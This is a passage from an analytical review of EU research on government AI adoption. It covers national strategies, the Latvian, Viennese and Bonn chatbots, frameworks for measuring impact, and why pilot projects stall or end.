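| Other measures | 92 | 8.8% |

The strategies mention data most often, and it accounts for 38.7% of the mentions in Hungary's strategy. They rarely mention funding, and they mention changes to working practices and culture only 22 times. Spain's strategy has 11 measures to improve skills, the German, Bulgarian, British and Swedish strategies have one each, and the Czech strategy has none.

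Van Noordt and colleagues thought that the emphasis on data might do less for adoption than governments hoped if the other barriers remained. They also worried about the reliance on private companies, since an administration without its own expertise may struggle to buy AI well or manage its suppliers. Gelderland did both with a supplier it had known for 12 years and a product whose mistakes any clerk could spot. Both would be harder with a model whose predictions nobody in the office could check.

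The counts of mentions need some care because they don't show how large each measure is. Poland's proposal that each department and local authority should spend at least 10% of its procurement budget on AI could matter more than a dozen awareness campaigns. Longer strategies also add more to the totals, and France's has 77 measures while Lithuania's has 14. As in 2020, some funding plans may be in other documents. The 2020 comparison counted countries and its successor counted mentions, so the two cannot show whether priorities changed.

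Like its predecessor, the 2023 study has no data on effects. The three projects also suggest that an AI strategy would leave out some causes of adoption. ARIB was responding to higher wages, and Gelderland was responding to a website accessibility law unrelated to AI.

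## Promised and actual change: chatbots and the measurement of impact

The systems in Estonia, Flanders and Gelderland all came into use, but an office can introduce an AI system without changing its service much. Van Noordt and Misuraca had looked for such changes in their 2019 chatbot paper, *New Wine in Old Bottles*, which covers UNA in Latvia, WienBot in Vienna and GovBot in Bonn. They chose these three because the chatbots were often mentioned and had won several awards between them, so they might show what other governments would build next.

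Studying the most admired chatbots suits a sceptical argument, because if they have not changed a public service, ordinary ones probably haven't either. The argument is weaker for GovBot, which Bonn was still testing.

### What the chatbots could do

Latvia's Register of Enterprises introduced the chatbot UNA in 2018 because people kept calling and emailing with more or less the same questions. UNA answered questions about registering or closing a company, on the register's website and in Facebook Messenger, and applicants could ask it how their applications were progressing. But people registering a company still had to collect, fill in, sign, stamp and submit the documents and pay the fees by the old procedure. The developers hoped that UNA would later carry out registrations.

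According to early figures, 44% of the questions people asked UNA were general ones that it could easily handle. The number seems to come from a page about an award for UNA. It doesn't measure the staff time saved, because someone who asks a chatbot a question at midnight might never have phoned, and others may phone anyway after a poor answer.

Vienna launched WienBot in 2017, after noticing that people searched the city's website thousands of times a month for information about its services. WienBot covered about 350 topics, including where to find a parking space, and could reply in the local dialect. But it only passed on information the city had already published. If you told it you had lost something, it gave you a link to the lost property office.

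Two software companies, Publicplan and Materna, developed GovBot for German public administration. In Bonn it provided opening hours and application forms, helped people fill in the forms, and booked appointments. Someone who needed a licence plate could arrive with the right form correctly filled in, but still had to go to the office.

Van Noordt and Misuraca concluded that the chatbots had brought only first-order change. Staff would have more time for complicated cases, but the procedures stayed the same. Abbas, Følstad and Bjørkli (2022) describe three levels of chatbot service. WienBot was at the lowest level, where a chatbot gives general information to anonymous users. UNA came a little closer to the second, where the chatbot uses information about the individual user, because it could report on an application. None of the three chatbots reached the highest level, service negotiation.

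The evidence for this conclusion is uneven. Van Noordt and Misuraca relied on documents they found online and held no interviews, and they acknowledged that some organisational changes might not have been reported online. The finding about transactions is fairly solid, because an outsider can easily check whether a chatbot lets people register a company. Whether the register's staff now work differently is much harder to tell from a website. Even the evidence of extra time for complicated cases came largely from what the organisations and their suppliers expected or reported, with no before-and-after measurement.

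The chatbots were also very new when they were studied. SATIKAS took about seven years to come into regular use, and the wider change in ARIB's checks came after that, so a study of SATIKAS in 2013 would also have found no second-order change.

### Ten websites or ten chatbots

Each chatbot covered only the work of the organisation that ran it. For example, UNA can tell a woman in Riga who wants to open a café how to register the company, but it cannot help with the permits, premises, bank account and tax advice she also needs. Van Noordt and Misuraca warned that if every office built its own chatbot, people who now search ten government websites would have to talk to ten chatbots instead. They would also have to give the same information several times, because the offices did not share enough data.

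The authors thought it was harder to replace the procedures behind a transaction than to provide the technology for it. Most countries already had some form of electronic identity, which can be combined with online payment and electronic signatures to complete a transaction. The authors suggested asking whether some of the procedures could be simplified or dropped.

In the JRC's 2020 report, Misuraca and van Noordt discussed a related worry raised by Andersen and colleagues, who call it "digital sclerosis". Technology can make an office's procedures more rigid, so that the office responds less well to changes in demand and hears fewer ideas from its staff. A chatbot could contribute by making a tedious form bearable enough that people stop complaining about it.

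Estonia has tried to avoid the ten chatbots with Bürokratt, which its government planned as a network of assistants that people could use as a single channel to the state. Dreyling, McBride and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from it for the use of AI in the public sector in *Navigating the AI Maze*. A shared assistant would solve part of the problem, since the café owner would no longer need to know which office to ask. But she may still have to give the same address five times unless the offices also share data and combine their procedures.

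In 2023, four years after the chatbot paper, government chatbots still mostly gave simple advice and information. The 2019 finding therefore held up as a general description, though any of the three chatbots may have gained new functions since. A chatbot built on a large language model can respond to questions for which nobody has prepared an answer, so a list of 350 topics is no longer much of a constraint. But if the lost property office has no online claims procedure, a chatbot that answers questions about lost property better will not create one.

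AI agents that operate websites on a user's behalf complicate the argument. Such an agent could fill in the forms of ten offices for the café owner and spare her most of the work, while the offices stayed as separate as before. In the papers' terms that would still be first-order change, though she might reasonably think her dealings with the state had been transformed. The distinction between the two orders describes what happens inside government, so it can leave out a large change for the citizen.

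### How to measure the impact

Van Noordt and Misuraca's second ICEGOV paper of 2020, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence technologies in public services*, proposed a framework for assessing what AI systems do once governments use them. The fifth chapter of the JRC's 2020 report sets out such a framework in detail. Misuraca and van Noordt wrote there that many claims about the effects of AI came only from technical tests of algorithms in controlled conditions. They cited a review that found AI systems for breast cancer were often less accurate in real life than their vendors claimed.

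The framework starts from the system and the conditions in which an office introduces it. These conditions influence how far the organisation changes, and that change affects the administration, its services and society. Ethical rules and regulation apply throughout the process. The table applies the framework to a hypothetical chatbot for registering companies.

| Part of the framework | What an evaluator would look at |
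| --- | --- |
| The AI system, the level of government and the policy field | A chatbot that a national business register runs |
| Digital infrastructure and organisational resources | Access to the register's database; staff who keep the answers up to date |
| Development of digital government and digital society | Whether electronic signatures are valid; how many founders are used to dealing with offices online |
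| Organisational change | Whether staff do different work; whether the register has altered its procedure |
| Better administration | Calls and emails; staff time for each registration |
| Better public services | Days and effort that a founder needs to register |
| Social value | Trust in the register; whether starting a company has become easier for people who found it hard |
| Unintended or negative effects | Applications that fail because of a wrong answer; people who cannot use the chatbot |

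The evaluator would estimate these effects before the launch and compare them with what happened afterwards. Suppose the register receives 10,000 calls and emails a month and expects the chatbot to take over 4,400 of them. A year after the launch it receives 8,000, a fall of 2,000, which is less than half of what it expected. But if the number of people starting companies also fell by 10% that year, enquiries would probably have dropped to about 9,000 without the chatbot. The chatbot itself would then have reduced them by about 1,000.

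A simple before-and-after comparison would miss this. Misuraca and van Noordt recognised that it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise, and considered interviewing a control group of people who had introduced ordinary information technology. That would have been useful, because some apparent benefits of AI may come from putting a paper procedure online.

The register also has to decide which results would be good enough. Misuraca and van Noordt proposed taking the criteria from shared European values, the norms of good administration and governments' stated political priorities, and adding negative requirements, meaning things a system must not do. The register could decide, for instance, to withdraw the chatbot if more than 2% of its answers are wrong. Setting the limit in advance matters because an office that has already paid for a system may be tempted to find its error rate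 acceptable.

Misuraca and van Noordt's main measure of success was public value as government, businesses and citizens perceive it. They chose cases using Faulkner and Kaufman's model, which measures public value through outcomes, trust and legitimacy, service quality, and efficiency. They mention only in a footnote that citizens and businesses are likely to know little about the part AI plays in a service. This is a problem for the measure, because people can say whether registering a company was easy, but not whether the chatbot made it so. Surveys of perceived value would need support from measurements such as waiting times and error rates.

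The values can also conflict. In their 2024 chapter, van Noordt and colleagues examined the public values that drive governments' AI projects. The JRC report had already cited a scheme by Rose and colleagues with four ideals for digital government: professionalism, efficiency, service and engagement. UNA worked only in Latvian, so it could make the register more efficient without helping a founder who did not read the language. A project may also deliver a different value from the one that drove it. If a city introduces a chatbot to include more people and then finds that it mainly saves staff time, the project will still appear under inclusion in a list of intended values.

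### Whether anyone has applied the framework

The JRC planned a test with TNO, a Dutch research institute, using questionnaires from public managers, workshops with experts and at least ten in-depth case studies. Van Veenstra, Bodea and colleagues, including Misuraca and van Noordt, presented the method and a roadmap in a three-page conference paper, *Assessment of the use of artificial intelligence to support public services* (2020).

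A trial run of at least 30 questionnaires was meant to check the questions and test correlations between the conditions for AI and its outcomes. Thirty responses are enough to find a badly worded question but too few to estimate most correlations precisely. With 30 respondents, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.60, so the true relationship could be strong or absent.

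The JRC seems to have developed the framework further without making such assessments routine. *Beyond pilots* (Molinari, van Noordt and colleagues, 2021) offered a first version of a broader framework, with implications to be tested in later fieldwork. When Rodriguez Müller (2023) presented the JRC's research at a workshop in July 2023, she still listed impact assessment frameworks based on values as an area for action.

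Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), written for the British government, recommends comparing an AI system with the status quo and also covers value for money. It shares its basic idea with the 2020 framework but does not test that framework.

### Projects that ended after a trial

An assessment soon after launch can also be too early, because some systems do not last. Molinari and colleagues use "adoption" more narrowly than the other papers do, for the stage in which an office tries out and evaluates a system. They call a system's lasting integration into the office's work "implementation". By their account, many AI projects completed adoption but then ran into legal problems, biased recommendations or resistance from staff, and the offices dismantled part or all of the system.

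Some projects that AI Watch had listed as running in 2020 had ended by 2021, for reasons including public criticism, pressure from political opponents and court orders. Molinari and colleagues also thought that a successful pilot could stop when its funding ended or nobody was left to run it.

The best-known case in the JRC's 2020 report is SyRI, a Dutch system that combined data from several public bodies to identify people at higher risk of committing welfare fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life, and the government stopped using it. Regulators stepped in earlier in other cases. The Belgian police regulator banned a face recognition pilot at Zaventem airport, and the French data protection authority advised against pilots in two schools.

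None of these cases clearly shows a useful tool fading after a good start. SyRI ended because of its effect on people's privacy, and the Belgian regulator would not allow even a trial. The first Flemish day-care model is closer to what Molinari and colleagues had in mind, although the agency lost it before using it.

Offices announce launches more readily than closures, so it is hard to know how often projects end. *Beyond pilots* quotes a study by Bruno and colleagues of more than 150 pilots in digital public services, which found that the people in charge were not very inclined to share results in a structured way. An office may therefore repeat a trial that has already failed elsewhere. Molinari and colleagues suspected that AI projects were more likely to stall than ordinary IT projects, but said they had no firm evidence.

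Their remedies included closer links between AI and data policy and more work on explaining the decisions of AI systems. They also wanted governments to make more use of procurement that lets an office develop and test a product with suppliers before buying it. These measures should help with poor data, legal challenges and unsuitable products, but they would help less in an office whose staff do not want the system or whose only data scientist has left.

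*The dynamics of AI capability and its influence on public value creation*, the last of the six articles in van Noordt's doctoral thesis, deals with that kind of problem. In it, van Noordt and Luca Tangi found that more administrations were capable of developing AI than of bringing it into lasting use. Some lacked the expertise to maintain and update a system. Others met legal obstacles when they tried to deploy it, or could not change the organisation enough for the intended users to take it up. They thought that administrations had so far turned only a limited part of AI's potential into public value. This fits with the low share of recorded projects in operation, and it makes the number of pilots a poor guide to progress.

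### Does useful AI require a different organisation?

Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and Janssen (2025), in *AI-augmented government transformation*, go further and argue that governments have to transform themselves to use AI well. They interviewed experts about how public administrations bring AI into their work and analysed the answers with sociotechnical theory. This theory treats an organisation as a social system of people and structures and a technical system of tools and tasks that affect each other.

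If a model marks 50 benefit claims a week as suspicious, someone needs enough time to check them and enough authority to overrule the model. Claimants need a way to object, and the data team has to learn which warnings were wrong. Without these changes, officials may treat each warning as proof.

Tangi and colleagues mention the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused many people of fraud. They object that examinations of such cases often focus on improving the algorithm and pay too little attention to the organisation that used it. This is a strong point, because even a more accurate model will make mistakes, and an office without a good way to correct them will keep harming people.

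Tangi and colleagues are concerned with what has to change if AI is to work properly. In the 2019 chatbot paper, van Noordt and Misuraca described what had changed around three chatbots, and found AI in use but hardly any transformation. The two papers appear to conflict, but they address different questions, and it could be true both that governments need to reorganise and that most of them haven't.

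The claim is probably too strong for simple tools. Gelderland got useful transcripts from AmberScript without redesigning its council meetings, and WienBot could tell people where to park without reforming the city administration. Reorganisation seems much more important when a system influences decisions about people, or when most of its value depends on several offices sharing data. Expert interviews can identify changes that experienced people consider necessary. To show that these changes improve results, researchers would have to compare organisations that made them with similar ones that did not.

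Tangi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, which found that public servants followed an AI system's suggestion only when it matched the option they already thought best. If officials behave this way, a system could run for years and change very few decisions.
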